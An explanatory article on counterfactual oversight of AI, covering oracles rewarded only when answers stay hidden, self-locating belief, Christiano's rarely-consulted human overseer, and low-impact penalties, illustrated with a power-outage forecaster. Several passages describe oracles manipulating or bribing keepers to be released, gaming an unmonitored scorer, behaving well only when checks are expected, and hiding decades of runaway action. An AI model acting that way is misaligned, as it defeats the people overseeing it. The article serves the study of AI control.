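# Judging an AI by a world without it: self-locating uncertainty in counterfactual oversight

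## Background: predictions that change the world, and beliefs about one's own place in it

Counterfactual oversight is a family of proposals for controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) by asking what would happen without it. Under one proposal, designers reward a question-answering system only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. Under another, they compare events with what would have happened if they had never switched the system on. Both rely on an absence condition, the supposition that the AI did not run or had no influence. This supposition is odder for the system than for an outsider, because a program working out what happens in its absence is running at that moment. The topic therefore draws on two largely separate bodies of work, one in statistics and AI safety about predictions that change what they predict, and one in philosophy about beliefs concerning who,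 where and when one is.

### Why answering is a way of acting

In this literature, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the idea as a way to keep a very capable system safe, and found that even this narrow approach raises considerable difficulties. The idea is appealing because a system that cannot move money or run machinery has few direct means of doing harm. But people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly boxed oracle can influence people this way, and that a skilled enough one might get its keepers to give it more control through blackmail, bribery or feigned benevolence. Because nobody knows how persuasive a future system could be, they assume the worst. In their model, at least one possible output leads to the oracle's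 release, and release carries the highest reward, so an oracle that maximises reward gives that output.

An AI's answer can also change events when the AI isn't trying to escape. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces this worry to a long debate over whether anyone can predict social events at all, whose early participants included the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and the sociologist Robert Merton in 1948. Machine-learning researchers now speak of performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as a situation where the act of predicting can change reality. People often make predictions for this purpose. In a medical example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), doctors estimate a patient's risk of an illness in order to prevent it, and if they succeed, the forecast looks wrong.

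### A forecaster of power failures

Electric utilities face the same loop. Before a storm, they move repair crews into the areas where they expect damage and ask other utilities to lend more, which can cost a large utility tens of millions of dollars a day. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour, 2026) uses the output of two AI weather models to predict outages in 2,491 American counties one to five days ahead. It counts an outage as an event only if the customers without power equal at least 5% of the county's housing units and the outage lasts a day or more. The median event lasted 30 hours. Crews already in place could easily shorten an outage of that length by more than six hours, which would bring it below the one-day threshold. A forecast that brings crews to the area could therefore remove the event it predicted from the record.

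In an example with invented numbers, a single district has a single forecaster, an oracle that reports each evening the probability of a power failure the next day. One day in five is rough. On a rough day, the chance of a failure is 40% if the crews stay at their depot and 10% if they wait in the district. On a calm day with the crews at the depot, it is 5%. The operators send the crews out whenever they read a forecast of 20% or more. They have no other warning, so the crews stay at the depot when nobody reads the forecast.

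On the eve of a rough day, the forecaster cannot report an accurate probability. If it reports 20% or more, the crews go out and the true chance drops to 10%. If it reports less than 20%, they stay at the depot and the true chance is 40%. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes the same problem with Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing if and only if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing works perfectly, so any forecast makes itself inaccurate.

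The same paper proposes forecasting separately for each possible response. Here that would mean reporting "40% if the crews stay, 10% if they go", and both figures would be right whatever the operators did next. This works well as long as the answer affects the outcome only through the response, and the designers have specified that response. It is much less reassuring for the oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke have in mind, whose answer might influence its readers in a way nobody thought to list.

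### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Predictions can also be self-confirming, meaning that they come true because someone announced them. In a small simulation by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicts. If the company would otherwise have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, it makes 7.8, whereas a prediction of 10.5 comes out exactly right. Sometimes several answers can confirm themselves. In an example of Heitzig's, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Whether the oracle announces 10% or 90%, the announcement makes that figure correct. Her question gives the oracle no basis for choosing between the two answers, but the choice changes her startup's chance of success.

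Which forecast an oracle gives depends on how its designers score it. They usually use a proper scoring rule, a reward that is highest, on average, when the forecaster reports its true expectation. A common one penalizes the forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose a failure has a 40% chance, and reading the forecast can't change that chance. An honest report of 40% then has an average penalty of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a report of 30% or 50%.

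The guarantee no longer holds once the report affects the outcome. Suppose the utility publishes its forecasts, and that on a hot, calm evening a forecast of 99% would lead every household to charge its batteries and chill its rooms at once, overloading the line and making the probability of failure 99%. A forecast of 5% would change nobody's habits and would also be correct. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average penalty is 0.0475 for the harmless one and 0.0099 for the one that causes the blackout, because a near-certain event is easier to score well on. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* states the general worry that scoring an oracle on accuracy gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

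Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the designer's dilemma in *The Scientist AI*. They work at LawZero, an organisation that is trying to build a predictor with no goals of its own. Such a predictor risks systematic error if it ignores its own influence, but if it takes that influence into account, it may have an incentive to choose answers that make themselves true. They propose training it only on counterfactual questions, about how probable an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to such questions remains an open problem. The absence condition is the limiting case, in which we suppose that the predictor gives no answer or that nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "counterfactual oracle" for an oracle that is rewarded only when its answer stays hidden. Such an oracle has no reason to prefer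 the blackout, because nobody charges a battery in response to a forecast they haven't seen.

Before a rough day, the absence condition yields a reported blackout risk of 40%, but the operators read the report and send out crews, so the actual risk is 10%. Heitzig objects that once someone has read the answer, the premise that nobody would read it is false, and the answer describes the wrong world. The strength of this objection depends on who is asking. Operators deciding whether to send crews need to know the risk if they don't, so 40% is the right figure for them. But for a hospital that wants to know whether to expect a blackout tomorrow, that figure is four times too high.

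### Learning that something is so and making it so

"Supposing the forecaster had no influence" can mean two things, and explaining the difference requires conditional probability. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that B holds. Informally, it is how often A holds among the cases where B does.

Suppose that over 100 days, the forecaster reports 40% before each of 20 rough days and 5% before each of 80 calm ones. The crews go out on the rough days, and failures occur on 2 of them. They stay at the depot on the calm days, and failures occur on 4 of them. So the probability of a failure is 10% given that the crews are out, and 5% given that they are not. Crews at the depot are a sign of a calm day, but a newcomer with only these records might conclude that the crews cause blackouts.

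Ordering the crews to stay at the depot every day doesn't change the wind. The 20 rough days now bring 8 failures, the calm days still bring 4, and the failure rate is 12%. Statisticians call such an order an intervention, which means setting a variable directly without changing its causes. They write it with a "do", so P(failure | crews at depot) is 5% while P(failure | do(crews at depot)) is 12%. Nick Bostrom uses the standard example of a barometer in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain.

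*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats each prediction that its system releases as an intervention, so that the prediction cannot also count as evidence about whatever produced it. The distinction between an intervention and evidence matters just as much when the system itself is absent. Finding that a forecaster is off tonight may be evidence that a storm has already cut the power to its computers, whereas switching it off by hand provides no evidence of a storm.

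### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

Even if the designers settle all of this and give the forecaster a full description of the world, including every run of its own program and which of those runs people read, the description could still leave open which run is the present one. A belief about that is a self-locating belief, which concerns who, where or when one is rather than what the world as a whole is like.

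*Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells the two standard examples, both from 1979. In the first, the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and he could not learn this from any further fact about the world, because he already knows them all. The entry compares this to having the whole map without the "you are here" arrow. The second example, from John Perry, shows why knowing one's own place matters for action. Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so he could tell him about the mess. He stopped and attended to his own cart only when he realized that he was that shopper.

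Programs can end up in the gods' predicament more easily than people can, because anyone can run the same program twice on the same input. Each run is an instance. If the utility runs the forecaster twice on the same weather data, once for the control room and once as a test that nobody will read, neither instance's evidence shows which of the two runs it is.

With exactly two instances, an even split of belief between them seems natural. It is harder to decide how to divide belief when the number of instances depends on something uncertain. The best-known case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought it into the philosophical debate. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug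 makes her forget each waking. She knows all of this. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

One answer is 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew beforehand that she would wake, so waking gives her no reason to change her mind. The other answer is 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of all the wakings would follow heads.

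Elga defends 1/3 with an argument that does not rely on repeating the experiment. On waking, Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The two tails situations feel the same from the inside and belong to the same world, so she should find them equally likely. The researchers could just as well toss the coin after the Monday waking, since they need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. If Beauty then learned that it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin had not yet been tossed, and should give heads 1/2. Heads and Monday is therefore as likely as tails and Monday. This makes all three situations equally likely, so heads gets 1/3.

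The difficulty with Elga's answer is that Beauty's confidence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although, as he concedes, she has learned nothing new about the world. He argues that her own position in time has become relevant to her belief about the coin. If today is Monday, heads has a chance of 1/2, and if it is Tuesday, heads is impossible, so she must average over the two. Those who answer 1/2 argue that her confidence should stay the same because she has learned nothing new.

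Two general principles dominate the wider debate, and Olle Häggström calls them the main candidates in *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from a set of observers in the actual world, called your reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you weight each possible world by the number of observers in it who could be you. The two can give very different probabilities. In an example from Carlsmith's *A Stranger Priority* (2022), God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and a million if it lands tails. Someone who wakes up in this world should give heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA and about one in a million under SIA.

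### Three questions about the absence condition

The absence condition may not be well defined for the system itself. The forecaster has to estimate the chance of a blackout assuming either that it is not running or that nobody will read its report, and the fact that it is running may be evidence against the first assumption.

The utility might run one instance of the forecaster when it hides the answer and a thousand when it publishes, or the reverse. A forecaster that counts instances, as required by the self-indication assumption (SIA), could then assign the hidden case a different probability from one that follows a rival principle of self-location, the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

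If the forecaster's reward depends entirely on the few days when its answer stays hidden, whoever controls what happens on those days may be able to manipulate what it reports on all the others.

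## Hiding the answer or not consulting the overseer

A utility company could remove its forecasting AI's incentive to manipulate anyone by switching it off each evening before the operators open its report. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such a design and find it safe but useless, because the AI would have no incentive to give a good answer either. Their counterfactual oracle is rewarded for accuracy only on a small, random share of occasions, when nobody reads its answer. The AI runs every time, and the random draw affects only whether anyone sees the answer.

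### Paying for answers that nobody reads

Under this scheme, the forecaster in the invented district would write down o, its probability of a power failure the next day, each evening. A random device would then hide the report with a probability of, say, 1%. This event is called the erasure, written E. After an erasure, an automatic program would keep the report hidden, wait a day, check the outage log and score the report. Without an erasure, the forecaster would get a reward of zero and shut down before the operators opened the report.

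Let F be 1 if the power fails and 0 if it doesn't, let S(F, o) be a proper scoring rule, and let I_E be 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o).

The forecaster's expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by its average score after one. It can't change that probability, so it does best by maximising the average score. With a proper scoring rule, that means reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given the erasure E. Since nobody reads the report after an erasure, this value doesn't depend on what the report says.

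Armstrong and O'Rourke take their scoring rules from a standard family. For any curve g that bends upwards, with slope g′, the score is S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o). This is the height, at F, of the line tangent to the curve at o. The average score over F is the height of that line at m, the expected value of F. The curve lies above each tangent line except at the point where they touch, so the average score can't exceed g(m), and it equals g(m) only when o = m. If g(o) = o², the score is the familiar squared-error penalty plus F², a term that a hidden report cannot affect.

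The forecaster therefore reports 40% on the eve of a rough day. On the hot, calm evening when publishing a 99% forecast would cause a blackout, hiding that forecast gives it an average penalty of 0.93, compared with 0.0475 for an honest 5%. An output that would persuade the operators to release the oracle gains no reward either. If they read it, the reward is already zero, and if they don't, it persuades nobody and scores badly as a forecast.

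*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion using diagrams of what affects what. In these diagrams, an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. A biased coin puts the oracle in one of two modes. In "read mode", people see the answer, but the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to it. In "reward mode", the state of the world affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines the two cases in a single "twin" diagram, with one copy of the world where people read the answer and another where nobody does. Only the second copy affects the reward.

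The coin matters because a reward that depends on some condition can go wrong when the forecast helps to bring the condition about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. The forecaster announces a terrible jam there, which sends every driver to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict. The forecaster is never penalized for the false forecast about Route A, because nobody drives there and the forecast goes untested. A known fix divides each score by the probability of the condition under which the forecaster earned it, so rare conditions count for more. The counterfactual oracle doesn't need this fix because its report cannot change the erasure rate. Dividing by a constant 1% would multiply every score by 100 without changing which report is best.

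### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the scheme in the simulation of company profits described earlier. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. Publishing the forecast changes the profit to 70% of that base value plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes with an erasure.

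Company 20 has the base profit of 6 from the earlier example, so the trained network should forecast 6, although publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8. The self-confirming forecast is 10.5, the solution of x = 4.2 + 0.6x. A forecaster that published each forecast and then revised it to match the resulting profit would approach 10.5, moving from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53.

The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Publishing a perfect hidden forecast of b leads to a profit of 1.3b, so the forecast misses by 0.3b. If each company comes up equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19. This confirms that learning from erased episodes alone produces the hidden-answer forecast, but it is weak evidence about manipulation, because the network could output only a number and could not search for an answer that would earn it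 more by changing the world. The result doesn't settle whether this kind of training would give a more capable system the motives that the reward formula suggests.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range in such cases. Heitzig assumes that a higher announcement never lowers the outcome, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those its individual values would produce. Under these assumptions, Heitzig proves that the range lies between the outcome when the oracle declines to answer and the self-confirming value that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. For company 20, the range is 6 to 10.5, and the counterfactual oracle reports only the lower end. The theorem doesn't cover the eve of a rough day, when a higher forecast lowers the risk.

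The hidden condition is more useful when a question has several self-confirming answers. Suppose the question is which company will earn the most, and the oracle publishes a company's name and base profit. Company 6 has a base profit of 20, but being named raises its profit to 26, more than the 25 that company 1 earns without publicity. Any of the first six companies would earn the most if the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that in such cases an ordinary oracle is determining the outcome more than describing it. A counterfactual oracle can only name company 1.

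### Acting as if the answer stays hidden

Armstrong and O'Rourke write that their oracle chooses its answer "as if it expected nobody to ever read it", but the oracle doesn't have to expect this. Suppose that, the day before a rough day, a well-informed forecaster is 99% confident that the operators will read its report. Reporting 40% gives a reward of 0 if they read it and −0.24 on average if they don't, so the expected reward is −0.0024. The expected reward for reporting 30% is −0.0025, so the forecaster prefers 40%. A forecaster that was certain of an erasure would expect −0.24 and −0.25 instead, and would also prefer 40%.

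Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) show in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that this holds generally, and call the result effective disbelief. They compare two gamblers. One is sure that a coin will land tails. The other is not sure, but if the coin lands heads, will receive the same fixed sum regardless of the bet. Both will bet on tails at any odds.

Their proof concerns an event Z that the agent is to treat as impossible, which for the forecaster is the event that somebody reads its report. The agent receives a constant c if Z happens and its ordinary reward otherwise. The expected value of any way of behaving is then

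c × P(Z) + P(not Z) × (expected reward given not Z).

If the agent cannot change the probability of Z, the first term is the same whatever it does, and the second is a fixed positive multiple of what it would expect if Z were impossible. The behaviour that maximises the sum therefore also maximises that expectation. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow.

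The result applies to systems that act as well as those that answer questions. In the main example, a robot at a concert hands wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. It gets a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if it asks for identification, or if a human, who checks 1% of arrivals, finds a mistake. Half the people are old enough, and judging by appearance is right two times in three. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which averages 0.99 points a person, compared with about 0.50 for judging by appearance. If the designers count its points only when the human checks, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

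A forecaster that believes nobody will read its report gives the same risk forecast as one that is rewarded only when nobody reads it, but the two can answer other questions differently. Suppose the utility also asks how many crews will need hotel rooms tomorrow, and scores that answer every day. A forecaster that believed its reports always stayed hidden would answer "none" before every rough day and would almost always be wrong. One with accurate beliefs would get the number right, because the restricted reward applies only to its risk forecast.

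The two forecasters also respond differently to evidence that the operators are about to read the report. A forecaster that assigns zero probability to this also assigns zero probability to the evidence, so updating on it with the usual formula for conditional probability would mean dividing by zero. A forecaster with accurate beliefs can accept the evidence, but every possible report then earns it zero reward, so it has no reward-based reason to report 40% rather than 99% or a plea for release.

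So when the forecaster writes its report, it must be unsure whether an erasure will happen. In principle, the exact probability it assigns to an erasure doesn't matter, provided it is above zero and doesn't vary with the report. In practice, the smaller that probability, the less the report affects the forecaster's expected reward. At 1%, reporting 40% instead of 30% changes the expected reward by only 0.0001, which almost any other reward could outweigh.

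### The coin, the scorer and the length of the episode

The random number generator has to be unpredictable to the forecaster. If the forecaster could predict that its report would not be hidden, it would again have no reason to report one number over another.

The coin also has to be beyond the forecaster's influence. With the squared-error penalty, an erased report before a rough day scores −0.24 on average and a published one scores zero, so a forecaster that could influence the coin would try to avoid erasures. If the designers added one point to every erased score, the average would rise to 0.76 and the same forecaster would try to cause erasures. The added constant makes no difference if the coin can't be rigged, but if an agent can rig it, the constant determines which outcome the agent favors.

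The coin must also be independent of the weather. Suppose that on some evening a rough day and a calm day are equally likely, and that the "erasures" are computer faults, which happen 4% of the time before rough days and 1% of the time before calm ones. Four in five erasures then come before rough days, so the forecaster reports a risk of 33%, while the true risk with the crews at the depot is 22.5%. The forecaster's answer is correct for evenings when the computer fails, but the operators wanted the risk whether or not it fails.

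Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer, which is a strong assumption when the system is very capable. The design protects the operators from persuasive text by sending the text to a program, so the program must withstand whatever the oracle might write to it. Nobody reads the erased answers, so no one could notice an attack. Limiting the report to a single number between 0 and 1 would help, but it would also rule out most of the questions people would want to ask a very capable oracle.

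The scorer also limits what people can usefully ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that to learn whether a medical treatment will work, the designers must test it whenever an erasure happens. The same applies in the district, where the crews stay at the depot after every erasure, so the scorer can check the forecast of 40% but never the figure of 10% for a rough day with the crews in place. To get that figure, the utility would need a standing rule that sent crews out after some erasures without anyone reading the report.

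The reward must also cover only one episode, which here means one report and its score. A forecaster rewarded for its total score over a year would have a reason to influence people through the 99% of reports that they read. For instance, it could persuade the operators to ask easier questions, which would improve its scores after later erasures. Everitt and colleagues add that their diagrams assume an agent that considers only what its decision causes. An agent that treated its own answer as evidence of what other runs of the same program will answer might also take the published reports into account. Armstrong and O'Rourke identify a related danger that arises within a single episode if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question.

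Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward from the effects of any answer, whether or not anyone reads it. The results of its released predictions can enter only the data for a later training run, and only as ordinary observations. The predictor therefore needs no random erasures, and it can still forecast what its own released answer will cause.

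Even rare erasures cause extra power failures. If 1% of reports are erased, the operators miss the warning before a rough day once every 500 days. This raises the risk of a failure on that day from 10% to 40%, which adds about one power failure in the district every four and a half years. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that avoids this because its erasures happen only in its "planning world", the model it uses to choose an answer. Operators could then read every report. But they would send crews out before every rough day, so nobody would again observe a rough day with the crews at the depot, and the forecast for that case would be only as accurate as the model.

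### Asking about the hidden case directly

The idea also works without a reward. Designers can use a plain sequence predictor, which takes in a series of observations and predicts the next one, if they add a special entry to its record each time an erasure happens. When they want a forecast, they append that entry to the latest observations and have the system predict what comes next. This works as long as, after the entry, the prediction has no effect on the next observation. On most evenings the entry is false, because the operators are about to read the forecast. It serves as a supposition, and a predictor that treated it as fact would be wrong about its situation.

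The designers can also do without the erasure signal. The predictor then needs a causal model that includes the device that hides its reports, and it chooses the forecast that would fit best if the device hid this one. This is harder because the predictor has no marked days to learn from and must work out what the operators do when they have nothing to read. Either variant lets the designers compare a forecast that assumes an erasure with one that doesn't. For company 20 these would be 6 and 10.5, and the gap shows how strongly a published forecast can influence the result.

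### An overseer whom the system almost never asks

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a rare random event for a different purpose. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes three familiar kinds of supervision, in which a system acts alone, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it. Christiano adds a fourth, in which the system consults a human with very small probability and otherwise does what it thinks the human would have told it.

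Suppose the utility lets a system send out the crews itself. Before each decision, the system tosses a biased coin, which in Christiano's illustration lands heads 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the system describes the situation to a human and asks for a verdict, which may arrive long after the decision. Otherwise, the system asks nobody. In both cases, it predicts what the human would say if the coin had landed heads, and acts on that prediction. The real verdicts test the predictor and supply it with examples.

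At that rate, a system that made one decision each evening would consult someone about once in 274 years, so the utility would need a much less biased coin. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a human ten times a day, and the human could spend an hour on each consultation. Christiano favors the scheme largely because it uses so little human attention, which is slow and expensive. He also argues that if the predictor is good, any failure is either a prediction error or a mistake the human would have made too.

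Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended $50,000 grant for the project. Christiano's summary of it, in the Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), identifies two difficulties. The system may do harm by predicting the human wrongly, and the human may have to judge matters too complex to understand unaided. The coin doesn't solve either problem, and it doesn't stop the system from influencing the verdict, because the system supplies the description the human relies on. If the system leaves out the cost of sending the crews, it can correctly predict that the human would approve, even though a better-informed person would have refused.

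As with the oracle, the coin must be unpredictable, or the system could behave well only when it expected a consultation. Christiano's scheme differs in that the rare event involves a human in the process, while an erasure prevents people from seeing the answer. The AI runs however either coin lands. If it runs once each evening, it can't infer from the fact that it is running whether its report will stay hidden or whether a human will be consulted, so it can suppose either without contradicting anything it knows about itself. It couldn't do so under a scheme based on what would have happened if it had never started.

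## Comparing the world with one in which the AI was never switched on

Hiding an oracle's answer removes only the influence of that answer. An AI that runs machinery or spends money can change the world even if nobody reads its output, so its designers need a comparison that covers everything it does. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the world in which the AI runs with one in which it never starts, and penalize the AI for the difference.

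Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what a very capable AI might do with a simple goal. It could shut down the internet to filter spam, or destroy every cell in a patient's body to cure her cancer. Listing everything such a system must not do is hard, so they would rather have it pursue its goal while leaving the world roughly as it would have been anyway. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) think this constraint may be easier to specify than human values, because people who disagree about whether an event is good can still agree that it is big.

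### A penalty and a signal that can fail

The AI maximises

U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the goal, R is a penalty for impact, and μ is the penalty's weight. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper limit that the AI can easily approach, so that it gains little from extreme measures.

The AI's start can't be certain, because the event that it never starts needs a nonzero probability. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore send the start signal down a wire that runs through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and under not-X the AI stays off. The penalty R depends on how much the world given X differs from the world given not-X. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability and leave open whether the AI should instead treat its absence as an intervention.

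The chance that the start signal is blocked can be minute, because P(A | not-X) does not depend on how likely not-X is. Using the start signal therefore disrupts normal operation less than erasure does. The utility had to hide 1% of its forecasts to score them, and lost those warnings. A low-impact AI needs no scores from the evenings when it is off, because it estimates the penalty from its own model of the world. A gas that blocks the signal once in a million evenings is enough.

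Armstrong used a similar device, an electron travelling down a wire, in his earlier post *Reduced impact AI*. He writes there that "we are banning anthropic reasoning", meaning that the AI has to consider hypotheticals in which it doesn't exist. He expects this to cause no trouble for a system that can simulate physics, since a blocked signal is an ordinary physical event with its own consequences.

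Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box for the unusual purpose of stopping outsiders from seeing whether it is on. If they could, that knowledge alone would make the two worlds different, however little the AI did.

### Why the comparison has to be coarse

Every action moves atoms, which move others, so the world after X soon differs from the world after not-X almost everywhere. Let w be one exact world, described down to the last particle over its whole history. That history includes whether the signal got through, so for every w, either P(w | X) or P(w | not-X) is zero. If the designers sum the absolute differences between the two probabilities over all exact worlds, they get 2, the largest possible total, whether the AI prints one forecast or takes over the planet.

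A penalty that is the same for every action doesn't affect which action the AI chooses. The reference article *low impact* warns that this failure could appear late. An AI with a crude model of its surroundings might keep its impact small during training, then stop limiting it at all once it learned enough physics to see that everything it does affects everything else.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, also fails. The divergence from P to Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P(outcome) divided by Q(outcome). If P allows an outcome that Q rules out, this means dividing by zero, and the divergence is infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein note that it is infinite from the not-X distribution to the X distribution, since a blocked signal is certain given not-X and impossible given X. The divergence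 generally differs between the two directions, but here it is infinite in both, because a signal that gets through is certain given X and impossible given not-X.

Their main remedy is coarse-graining. The designers choose a long list of variables and put all worlds with the same values into one cell. A world where the AI ran can now share a cell with a world where it didn't, so both conditional probabilities can be above zero. If V stands for a full set of values, the penalty is the largest gap over all cells:

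R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They would ideally use millions or billions, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without changing some. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI only estimates how its actions would shift their probabilities. The designers must leave out anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use, but they can include the whole county's electricity use if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise.

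Comparing probabilities also avoids penalizing an AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. In one example, an AI makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election but made neither result noticeably more likely in advance, so it adds almost nothing to R. *low impact* questions this leniency by asking whether an AI could release a poison as long as it didn't know whom it would hurt.

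Choosing variables by physical size doesn't work either. Naiff and Goel recount an objection of Armstrong's in which the AI's actions very slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. The list of variables has to reflect what people care about, which brings back some of the problem the low-impact approach was meant to avoid.

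### The penalty with two variables

The penalty is easy to compute for the invented district because there are only two variables: where the crews wait and whether the power fails. Suppose tomorrow is a rough day and the forecaster has identified it as one. If the gas blocks the forecaster's start signal, the operators get no report and the crews stay at the depot. If the forecaster starts, it can report any whole percentage, and a report of 20% or more sends the crews out.

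| | Crews out, failure | Crews out, no failure | Crews at depot, failure | Crews at depot, no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster never starts | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Starts and reports 20% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts and reports 19% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Reporting 20% gives gaps of 0.10, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60, so R is 0.90. Reporting 19% leaves every cell as it would have been, so R is zero.

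Let u be 1 minus the squared error of the forecast. A report of 20% then scores 0.90 on average and a report of 19% scores 0.716, so without a penalty the forecaster reports 20%. With the penalty, the 20% report scores 0.90 − 0.90μ and the 19% report still scores 0.716. Once μ passes about 0.20, the forecaster reports 19%. The penalty has then worked as designed, but it has removed the forecaster's only benefit, because the crews stay at the depot and the chance of a power failure is 40% instead of 10%.

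Whether the Kullback–Leibler divergence is usable also depends on the choice of variables. If the designers record only whether the power fails, the divergence for a report of 20% is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. If they also record whether the crews go out, both values are infinite again, because the crews never go out without a report. The largest gap is finite in both cases, but it rises from 0.30 to 0.90 when the crews are included.

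### What knowing about the AI would reveal

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures depends on how much it matters to know whether the AI started. They take a large set of utility functions, ideally including everything that people might care about, and a large set of other facts. Writing v for a utility function and k for a collection of known facts, the penalty is

R = max |E(v | k, X) − E(v | k, not-X)|.

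The set has to exclude functions that depend directly on X. The intuition is that knowing whether a low-impact AI started should not be especially informative compared with knowing other facts.

A hospital in the district cares about power failures but not about where the crews wait. On the eve of a rough day, learning that the forecaster had started and reported 20% would lower the expected number of failures by 0.30. If the crews are at the depot, learning that tomorrow is calm instead of rough would lower it by 0.35. The forecaster matters nearly as much to the hospital as the weather does, so its impact is high by this measure too.

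A third approach equates low impact with being undetectable. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine someone who lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today can tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person's impact was presumably very small. For the AI, they take a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years ahead, and suppose an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power examines it. The AI must estimate how strongly that reasoner's evidence would favour X over not-X. *Reduced impact AI* uses the ratio P(slice | X) / P(slice | not-X), which is close to 1 if the slice contains no evidence either way.

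A reasoner with perfect data might always find some clue, so Armstrong and Levinstein suppose that it receives a growing random sample of the data. They define R as the share it needs before one hypothesis is, on average, more than ten times as good an explanation as the other. R is larger for an AI that leaves fewer traces, so the designers would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty, for example by using 1 − R.

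A penalty defined as a ratio can also become enormous when its denominator is close to zero. *Low impact* describes one such penalty, proposed on a whiteboard, which alarmed the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An AI with that penalty would spend all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties.

A reader of *Reduced impact AI* objected that a sufficiently capable AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year cleaning up the evidence. This would be a large task, because light leaving the Earth would carry a record of those years into space. The AI would have to intercept that light and then hide whatever it had used to do so. The objection is stronger if the comparison uses only a short list of variables, because an AI in control of the world could set them to the expected values. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and say that the purpose of coarse-graining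 is to stop the AI before it gains that much control.

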